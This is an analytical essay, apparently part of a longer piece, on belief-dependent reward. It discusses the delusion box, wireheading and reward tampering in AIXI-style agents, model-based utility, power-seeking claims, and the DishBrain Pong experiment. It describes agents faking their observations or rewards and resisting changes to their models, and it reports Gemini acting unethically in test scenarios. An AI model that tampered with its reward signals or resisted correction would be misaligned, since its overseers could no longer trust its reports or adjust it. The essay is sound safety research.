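Anyone can also look into the maze and see whether the rat has found food, but to check its reward for information, they would need to know what the rat believed and how its model interpreted the cue. That model could be wrong. Suppose an agent thinks its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 65 per cent. If it considers two states equally likely, it expects to gain 0.19 nats of information from a reading, while an agent that knew the sensor's true accuracy would expect 0.05. Cooper and Velasquez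 found that agents did more harm by overestimating the accuracy of their observations than by underestimating it, because they committed themselves on too little evidence.

The robot gets reward from a charger only when it is in the right square, so a mistaken belief about its position produces no reward. When reward is computed from beliefs, a mistaken change of belief produces reward as readily as a correct one. This matters most for an agent that can control its own observations.

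## The delusion box: controlling one's own observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents that can rewrite their own observations. A device called the delusion box sits between each agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program it to pass observations through unchanged, alter them or replace them. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents and concluded that three, including an ordinary reward maximiser, would use the box to deceive themselves.

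The delusion box stands for anything that gives an agent control over its own inputs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving. Their real-world example is virtual reality, which people develop partly to fool their own sense of reward. Such behaviour is often called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word only for reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the measurement of its reward.

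### Four agents with different aims

All four agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility across the rest. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful here because poor reasoning can't explain its failures.

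At each step the agent sends a program to the box and an ordinary action to the world beyond it. It doesn't know at first that its actions have these two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that a box exists. The agents differ in what they value:

- The reward-seeker receives a number between 0 and 1 with each observation, and that number is its utility.
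- The goal-seeker earns 1, once only, when its observations satisfy a stated goal. Each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeker earns 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant date. Its utility is the negative of the total prior probability of the worlds it has not ruled out.

### Who uses the box

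The reward-seeker can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that a box exists, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

P > P × r + (1 − P), or P > 1 / (2 − r)

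The agent uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that one exists if r is 0.5, or 91 per cent sure if r is 0.9. It may well switch earlier, because the calculation also assumes that trying to use a nonexistent box earns nothing. An agent that expected 0.5 from ordinary life with or without a box would switch at 50 per cent. If a failed attempt didn't reduce that agent's reward, any chance of a box would be enough.

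*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with one square where a visiting agent can replace all its later rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶. For a reward-maximising agent, doing so is the rational choice "almost by definition".

The goal-seeker compares how long it would take to fake success with how long it would take to succeed. If faking takes n observations and succeeding takes m steps, it uses the box once the probability P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. If n is 1 and m is 6, a probability of just over 3 per cent is enough.

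The prediction-seeker uses the box because learning that it has one is easier than learning how the world works. Each wrong prediction rules out worlds that held at least half of the remaining probability, so a predictor makes about −log₂(p) mistakes before it settles on a world with prior probability p. Suppose worlds with a box have a combined prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰, and the agent's actual world, which is complicated, has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent needs about 10 mistakes to learn that it has a box, but about 1,000 to learn to predict its world. Once it knows about the box, it can program it to show only zeros and predict every later observation correctly.

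The knowledge-seeker learns nothing from those zeros, because a box in any world would show them when programmed to. In the same example, the box cannot help it reduce the probability of the remaining worlds below 1/1,024, so it has to look at the world outside to get closer to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, though it might still use it sometimes. This optimal agent plans with full knowledge of the true world, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They call all these results "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than theorems and proofs.

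The 2011 knowledge-seeker also has a defect. It prefers observations that it considers improbable, so in a world with real randomness it is as vulnerable to a noisy television as a curious agent is. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this problem. If the agent's box could produce coin flips, the agent could surprise itself forever. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau allowed that one could call the defective behaviour "self-delusion".

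Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed the agent by rewarding it for information gain, which active inference calls epistemic value. They showed that the new agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids traps it could never leave.

### An outside reward is no protection

The prediction-seeker's reward depends on what it expected, and it can earn more by understanding the world, but also by making the world more predictable or refusing to observe it. The other agents show that belief-dependence doesn't cause this failure, even though the prediction-seeker on its own looks like strong evidence against belief-dependent rewards.

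| Agent | Does its reward depend on its beliefs? | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | No | Yes |
| Goal-seeker | No | Yes |
| Prediction-seeker | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeker | Yes | Not consistently |

The reward-seeker's reward comes from outside and doesn't depend on what the agent expects, but the agent still prefers to fake it. Three of the agents use the box because it can supply everything their utility requires. The knowledge-seeker doesn't, because the box can't supply facts about the world outside it.

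Some of these agents lose more information about the world than others. The reward-seeker has to falsify only its reward and can leave the rest of each observation alone, while the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less incentive to tamper with the observations that determine its reward when it also uses them to decide what to do, and more when its reward comes from a separate sensor.

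This difference becomes important if the agent can die. Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to change the agent's code. In a simple case, a reward-seeker with a delusion box gets the maximum reward for as long as its code is intact, so the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to survive. The prediction-seeker also needs to survive, but to watch for danger it must let in real observations, and it will fail to predict some of them.

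Suppose an agent that seeks correct predictions never looks outside its delusion box and has a 1 per cent chance of destruction at each step. It lasts 100 steps on average and makes about 100 correct predictions. If it looks outside at every tenth step, it gets half of its predictions at those steps wrong, but the risk drops to 0.1 per cent per step. It then lasts 1,000 steps on average and makes about 950 correct predictions. Looking outside is worthwhile for this agent, but it has no interest in the world beyond what it needs to stay safe.

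### Preferring particular observations

Most active-inference agents have fixed preferences for particular observations, unlike the prediction-seeker, which is satisfied with any observation it predicted. The lizard that prefers warmth, for example, would still score −2.13 for a cool reading it had predicted perfectly.

However, the lizard could program the box to give warm readings instead, and score −0.13 each time. If its preferences are about observations, keeping those preferences fixed doesn't protect it from the box, and it is in much the same position as the goal-seeker.

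Curiosity may delay the deception. Suppose the lizard can either use the box or walk to an unfamiliar rock that is warm with probability 0.8. The walk's average log preference is −0.53, but learning whether the rock is warm adds 0.50 nats, for a total of −0.03, so the walk scores higher than the box the first time. If the rock turns out to be cool, the lizard has nothing more to learn there, and the box then scores 2 nats higher than the walk.

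The essay *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* raises the same problem with a machine whose goal is a world full of paperclips. If the machine represents this goal as observing many paperclips, it could connect its sensors to a simple simulator that shows them. One answer is that evolution has given animals prior expectations that keep them alive. The essay considers this answer incomplete because people are often unsure what they want, whereas preferences in these models are usually priors that the agent never updates.

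The essay suggests that conflicting preferences may offer some protection against self-deception. A student who wants to feel successful might apply only to a university that is easy to get into. If she also wants a friend to think she is successful, she may apply to a harder one. The second preference makes it more difficult to deceive herself, but a box that controlled everything she saw and heard could satisfy both. A commenter on the essay proposes instead that people want their inner measures of success to stay close to what those measures represent, which is a preference about the world rather than about observations.

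Active inference allows such preferences, because a designer can define them on hidden states. Mazzaglia and colleagues explain that preferences about observations are convenient because they require only snapshots of the environment in the right condition. To define preferences on states, the designer needs the preferred states and the model in advance. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) finds state preferences useful when the designer already knows part of how the environment works.

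### Utility computed on a model of the world

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent uses its observations only as evidence to infer a model of the world, and computes its utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard wanted the remedy to work for many kinds of agent, because the knowledge-seeker's utility is too specialised for most purposes.

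Suppose a robot lizard whose goal is to be warm is on a cold ledge, and it assigns a probability of 0.2 to being warm. It programs the delusion box to show a warm reading. If its model includes the box, the reading is no evidence of warmth, so the probability stays at 0.2 and the robot's score at −1.73. But if its model treats the thermometer as 95 per cent reliable whatever the box does, the reading raises the probability to 0.83 and the score to −0.47, even though the robot is no warmer.

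The remedy therefore depends on the accuracy of the model. A robot with only a thermometer can't tell whether a switch warms the ledge or only changes the thermometer's reading, because the reading would be the same in both cases. It needs other evidence, such as a second thermometer or a battery that drains faster in the cold.

Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent has evidence of the true state. The agent earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area, but it can also put fake diamonds in its field of view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It saw the real diamonds before it added any fakes, and it can remove the fakes later. Keeping track of where the real diamonds are therefore helps a model that is trained to predict future observations.

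Even if an agent's model is accurate, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. In another of their examples, one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training replaces the first coding with the second, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world is different. An agent that foresaw this might try to stop its model from changing. Everitt and colleagues show that designing the agent to plan as though its current model will stay in use can remove that incentive.

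They also consider basing reward on the agent's whole history, including its actions. Such a reward could stop as soon as the agent programmed the box, whereas Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker is scored only on what it observes. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, a suitable reward function must exist, because a function that rewards only that exact sequence would work. But a designer who knew the right choices could program them in directly.

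*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses agents that use their current utility function to judge the predicted results of their plans, instead of maximising a future signal. This removes the incentive to seize the reward button. However, wireheading could return if the agent recognises objects well enough for ordinary scenes but still makes mistakes, because the plans that score highest may be the ones that exploit those mistakes.

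Hibbard's remedy also complicates the test for belief-dependent reward. The robot lizard receives no reward from outside, so the score that guides it changes with its beliefs. But that score is an estimate of the robot's actual temperature, which a change in belief alone doesn't alter, just as the corridor robot estimated the reward it would receive at the charger. The robot lizard's goal can therefore stay fixed while its score is wrong.

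### AIXI as a free-energy agent

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that AIXI is a kind of active-inference agent. They convert the value Q that AIXI gives each action into a probability proportional to e^Q, so the best action has the highest probability and therefore the lowest surprise. They conclude that AIXI's rule for choosing actions is equivalent to minimising expected free energy, and that it therefore includes curiosity.

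The conversion is sound, but it works for any agent that chooses the highest-scoring action. It resembles the conversion of the lizard's utilities into preferences, and it doesn't add a reward for information. AIXI, like the Bayes-optimal rat, would read the cue in the rat's maze because this helps it find food. Redescribing AIXI as a free-energy agent doesn't protect it from the delusion box, since it still makes the same choices.

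Their second argument concerns empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens next. It is high where the agent can bring about many distinguishable outcomes. If an agent can reliably leave a room by any of eight doors, its empowerment there is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, against 0.69 in a room with two doors. Hayashi and Takahashi study Self-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning to predict its own actions, and derive the relation

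variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence from the optimal policy

As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence falls to zero and the agent's variational empowerment reaches a maximum. "Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment" concludes from this that a universal agent seeks power for its own sake as well as for the reward that power can bring.

This doesn't follow from the equation. In the room with two doors, an agent with a divergence of 0.3 has a variational empowerment of 0.39. Learning can raise this to 0.69, but the agent would have to move to the other room to reach 2.08, and reducing the divergence gives it no reason to move. Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments and describe their results as primarily conceptual.

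An agent that did seek empowerment might find the box very attractive. A box that can display any of 256 pictures on command gives the agent ln 256, or 5.55 nats, of control over what it sees. Empowerment would then need the same remedy as reward, which is to measure the agent's effects on the world instead of on its own observations.

Hayashi and Takahashi also warn that an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity could still seek power. This counts against Ring and Orseau's suggestion that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. A knowledge-seeker has good reason to seek information outside the delusion box, but that goal doesn't give it a reason to treat people well. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences.

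### Language models as predictors

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, argues that language models minimise prediction error relative to their models of the world and have no underlying reward or utility function. When a model's output controls software or other tools, its predictions can change what it observes next.

The essay defines actions and goals as kinds of belief. An action is a belief that is more likely to be true because the agent holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the agent considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on what the agent does.

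Its main evidence comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial, but still behaved unethically in about a quarter of those cases. It did so more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. The essay's explanation is that Gemini continues whichever story seems most coherent. But an agent with fixed goals could behave the same way if it believed that nobody in a simulation would be harmed.

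The definition of a goal also excludes ambitions that seem unlikely to succeed, such as a child's hope of winning an Olympic medal. The essay acknowledges this gap and proposes a bias towards certain beliefs, strong enough that the agent's other beliefs adapt to them. That bias would be much like the donkey's stubborn expectation of good health, and would also need to be protected from contrary evidence.

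Whether a language model resembles Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker depends on what "minimising prediction error" means. While learning to predict existing text, a model can't choose the text, so it can reduce its errors only by predicting better. When it generates text, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, which gives it some control over what it observes, as a delusion box would. A model that used this control to avoid future errors could write the same word over and over. Language models can normally write varied text, so "minimising prediction error" describes the effect of their training better than it describes how they choose their words.

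## Neurons in a dish playing Pong: unpredictable input as punishment

Researchers have tried to train living cells by making their input unpredictable whenever they failed at a task. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, including Friston, 2022) describes DishBrain, in which cultured neurons controlled the paddle in a simulated game of Pong. The cells received no conventional reward, but their play improved within minutes. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) calls this "powerful, tangible evidence" that the free-energy principle is a real, physical principle.

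### The game

Each culture was a single layer of roughly a million cortical cells on a chip covered in electrodes. The cells came from mouse embryos or human stem cells. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location showed the ball's position relative to the paddle. The pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 per second when it was at the paddle.

Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the electrical spikes in two other regions of the chip. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. The layout was the same for every culture, so the cells had to reorganise their activity to play well. The next input depended on whether the paddle hit the ball.

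| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 75 mV | 150 mV |
| Rate | 100 pulses per second | 5 pulses per second |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a pause |
| Electrodes | All eight together | Random ones at random times |
| What follows | Play continues | The ball restarts in a random direction |

### Why the cells should learn

A culture could lower its free energy by predicting its input better, but only so far if the input is random. Suppose a miss brings 20 pulses, each equally likely to come from any of the eight electrodes. As with the television that had eight random channels, each pulse carries 2.08 nats of surprise even under a perfect model, so the 20 pulses carry 41.6 nats in total. The signal after a hit is always the same, so its surprise can fall almost to zero. A culture that minimises surprise should therefore learn to hit the ball.

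The experimenters still chose the goal, as the designers did for the car on the hill. By the same reasoning, if the experimenters had swapped the two signals, the cultures should have learned to miss the ball. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes the random pulses as a sort of punishment, though they don't hurt the cells.

### How much the play improved

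Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the following 15. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Separate samples | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes |
| Neurons with no input from the game | 42 | 20 cultures | No |
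| A chip with fluid but no cells | 80 | 6 chips | No |
| Random noise in software | 38 | 3 random seeds | No |

In the last 15 minutes, cultures of both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than all the controls. They also missed the first ball less often than before and had more rallies of over three hits. However, the human cultures started worse than the empty chips and the random noise, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The human cultures also never had significantly more long rallies than the empty chips.

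The paper's text reports the improvement as t-values, 10.44 for the human cultures and 6.15 for the mouse cultures. A t-value measures how clearly an average differs from zero, and it grows with the number of sessions. If each session is treated as a separate observation, the average improvements are about 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations. This treatment favours the result, because the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures.

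A consistent improvement can still be small. A commenter on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* read the paper's charts as showing about one hit per rally, with only a slight rise after five minutes, and thought the paddle covered almost half the screen. A paddle that hits half the balls by luck averages one hit per rally, and raising its success rate to 55 per cent would increase that average to only 1.22 hits.

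Kagan and colleagues also found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

### Intelligence and sentience

The paper's title and its claim of "intelligent and sentient behavior" drew more criticism than the game itself. Thirty researchers signed a letter of protest, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). According to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, they objected that the paper used "intelligent" and "sentient" without an established definition and that its results were too weak for such strong conclusions. They also worried that overselling would damage the credibility of science and provoke ethical debates based on a misunderstanding.

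Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had not oversold their results and had meant to give these words more modest meanings. In their usage, a system is sentient if it responds to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which need not involve feeling. They compared this usage to the technical sense of "surprise", noted that earlier work had found at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and suggested that papers include glossaries.

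The definition makes the claim defensible, since "sentient" then means little more than that the cells adapted to their input. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for conscious feeling. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the results were important but showed "simple" circuit responses, not intelligence in a dish.

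The reply didn't address the complaint that the results were weak, but it did concede that the original paper's introduction had left out earlier research the critics mentioned. R&D World describes earlier work of this kind, including robots that Steve Potter's laboratory connected to cultured rat neurons from around 1999 and a 2004 experiment in which Thomas DeMarse used 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated fighter jet.

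### Other explanations

The controls rule out some simpler explanations for the improvement. Pulses from the eight input electrodes could leak into the recordings and move the paddle without any activity from the cells. In early tests the software didn't filter out every pulse, so Kagan and colleagues made it ignore the motor regions whenever it sent one. With the new filter, chips without cells showed no learning, and neither did chips with kidney cells, which are electrically inactive. Greater paddle movement doesn't explain the improvement either, because software that moved the paddle at random moved it more than any culture did but played no better than the other controls.

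A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback:

- In the "stimulus" condition, hits and misses had the same consequences as before.
- In the "silent" condition, a miss stopped all input for the same length of time, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. Hits brought no special signal.
- In the "no feedback" condition, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play went on.

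Only the cultures in the stimulus condition improved significantly over time. In the last 15 minutes, the silent condition also produced longer rallies than the no-feedback condition, but by a smaller margin. Information about the ball's position therefore wasn't enough, and the cells' activity also had to affect their input.

Kagan and colleagues point out that this ranking matches how unpredictable the input was after a miss. Random pulses are very unpredictable, a random restart is less so, and a bouncing ball is fully predictable. But the stimulus condition also had a strong 150-millivolt signal after misses and a rapid burst after hits, and the silent condition had neither. Kagan and colleagues call their conclusions tentative partly because the stimulation differed between conditions. A researcher in Saitama, Japan, told Scientific American that it was not yet clear whether the neurons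 were making their environment predictable or responding to something else about the signals.

Ordinary changes in the connections between neurons might be enough to explain the learning. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) attributes learning in such systems to mechanisms like Hebbian plasticity, in which neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest that the rapid burst after a hit may stabilise connections and the random pulses after a miss may disrupt them.

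A simple model shows how a culture could improve without prediction. Suppose it has two possible patterns of connections, one that hits 60 per cent of balls and one that hits 40 per cent. A hit keeps the current pattern, while a miss switches it half the time. The culture then leaves the better pattern after 20 per cent of balls and the worse one after 30 per cent, so it eventually spends 60 per cent of its time in the better one. Its success rate rises from 50 to 52 per cent and its average rally from 1 hit to 1.08. In this model, any signal that disrupts connections would produce this improvement, even one the culture could predict perfectly.

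This doesn't contradict the free-energy principle, which allows many mechanisms. But if disruption alone explains the learning, the experiment gives no evidence that the cells were avoiding surprise.

### Random signals and a coach

A 2026 experiment suggests that random stimulation does not train all neural tissue well. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave mouse organoids, which are small three-dimensional clumps of brain cells, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart in a simulation (Science News, *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*).

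In the training described by UC Santa Cruz (2026), an organoid received no training signal while it balanced the pole. After each attempt, the software compared the organoid's average balancing time over the last 5 attempts with its average over the last 20. If the organoid hadn't improved, it received a training signal, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate. Ash Robbins, one of the researchers, compared the algorithm to a coach.

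*Lab grown brain cells just passed a classic AI test* (2026) reports a success rate of 46 per cent with this adaptive training and 4.5 per cent with random training. The University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods* gives a rate of 23 per cent for a version that delivered the adaptive training in cycles instead of continuously. So the choice of neurons mattered a great deal. The comparison with DishBrain is loose, because the tissue, task and signals all differed. But if unpredictable input after a failure were enough to teach neurons in general, random training should have done better.

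AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) adds that the drugs NBQX and APV together abolished the learning. These drugs block receptors that neurons use to excite one another, so the learning depended on communication between the cells. This result fits ordinary plasticity, but it would also fit active inference, since a culture would also need working connections to minimise its free energy.

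### A model nobody measured

The Pong experiment also leaves open whether the cells' reward depended on what they had learned. Kagan and colleagues controlled the randomness of the input, which is the same for every culture, but did not measure the cultures' models. As in the dark room, how surprising the input is also depends on the model.

Suppose random pulses are equally likely at each of eight electrodes, but a culture's model gives the next pulse a probability of 0.93 at one electrode and 0.01 at each of the other seven. The average surprise is then 4.04 nats per pulse, or 80.8 nats for a miss followed by 20 pulses. Once the culture has learned that all eight electrodes are equally likely, the same miss produces 41.6 nats. If the punishment is surprise, it depends on what the culture believes, so learning roughly halves it even though the pulses stay the same. If the punishment is the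 effect of 150 millivolts on the cells, learning doesn't change it. Both accounts predict that the cultures will learn to avoid missing.

We can't tell what the theory predicts for the silent condition without knowing the culture's model. In that condition, each miss led to four seconds without input, similar to a short stay in a dark room, and then a random restart. If a culture predicted the ball well, the restart would make a miss more surprising than continued play. If it predicted the ball badly, it might find the silence less surprising than the game, and so have a reason to miss.

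Kagan and colleagues used an indirect measure of surprise, the entropy of the cells' own activity. They divided the chip into clusters of electrodes and calculated

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a spike in a short interval. As they had predicted, this entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses. But the formula contains only how often the cells fired, not what they expected. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, H rises from 0.47 to 1 bit, whether or not anything surprising has happened. The increase after a miss remained when they adjusted for the number of spikes.

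After a miss, entropy was higher in the silent condition than in the stimulus condition, which is awkward because the silent cultures learned less. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy of the cells' activity doesn't mirror the entropy of the input. They call their findings supportive but not conclusive, and say that future work should explore the cultures' behaviour with a generative model.

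Later research has moved in that direction. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports 27 experiments on 12 cultures, which received pulses that depended probabilistically on hidden signals. At some electrodes, the neurons came to respond selectively to one hidden signal. The researchers compared the spread of these responses with Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation changes a belief. This is closer to measuring what a culture has learned, but the experiments tested perception, so they don't show what a culture would act to avoid.

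A more decisive experiment could give some cultures the same random sequence of pulses after every miss and others a new sequence each time, with identical voltage, rate and duration. If surprise was the punishment, the repeated sequence should lose its effect as the cultures learned to predict it. The comparison would have to fit into one session, because the cultures retain little from day to day.

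### The dispute with Byrnes

The experiment also became part of an argument about whether we can learn anything about brains from the free-energy principle. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes wrote that every concrete claim he had seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the principle. He accepts that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, but says people had this idea long before the principle.

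Byrnes gives the example of a thermostat, which one can describe as "predicting" a constant temperature and using a heater to make the prediction come true. He asks what would happen if two thermostats had to agree before the heater came on. He argues that the question is easy to answer if one thinks of the thermostat as a feedback system, and that talk of predictions only makes it harder.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a defender of the principle offered DishBrain as the missing example, arguing that the experiment is hard to make sense of without the principle. In the comments, the defender added that active inference is the remaining way to explain such a culture. Nobody can yet explain it by simulating every connection, the defender argued, since this has not worked even for a worm with 302 neurons, and a uniform culture lacks the regions and pathways that neuroscientists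 use to explain whole brains.

But the defender also accepted that a form of reinforcement learning that favours varied actions would be indistinguishable from active inference at this scale. If so, the experiment can't show that active inference is needed to explain the neurons' behaviour. When a commenter questioned the size of the effect, the defender admitted to having only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract, and later said the experiment was an example of a concrete claim, not evidence for the theory.

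The experiment partly succeeds as an example of a concrete claim drawn from the free-energy principle. Kagan and colleagues chose random input as the punishment because of the principle, and a researcher who thought only in terms of reward might not have tried it. The principle was therefore useful in designing the experiment, even if other theories can explain the result.

The free-energy account is less successful as a claim about an algorithm. Byrnes points out that after a failed prediction, the outcome shows what one should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't show which action would have been better. He concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for prediction and action. In DishBrain, the random pulses after a miss carry no information about whether the paddle should have gone up or down. The free-energy principle implies that the culture should find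 a way to avoid those pulses, but it doesn't specify how. The suggestion that hits stabilise connections and misses disrupt them does describe a possible method, but one can state it without mentioning free energy.

Even if researchers confirmed that method in a dish, it might not be how brains learn. The cultures were flat, with far fewer possible connections than even a small animal's brain, and they received no information about the paddle's position except through the signals about the ball. But they can show that cortical cells need neither a body nor a conventional reward to change their activity in response to its consequences.
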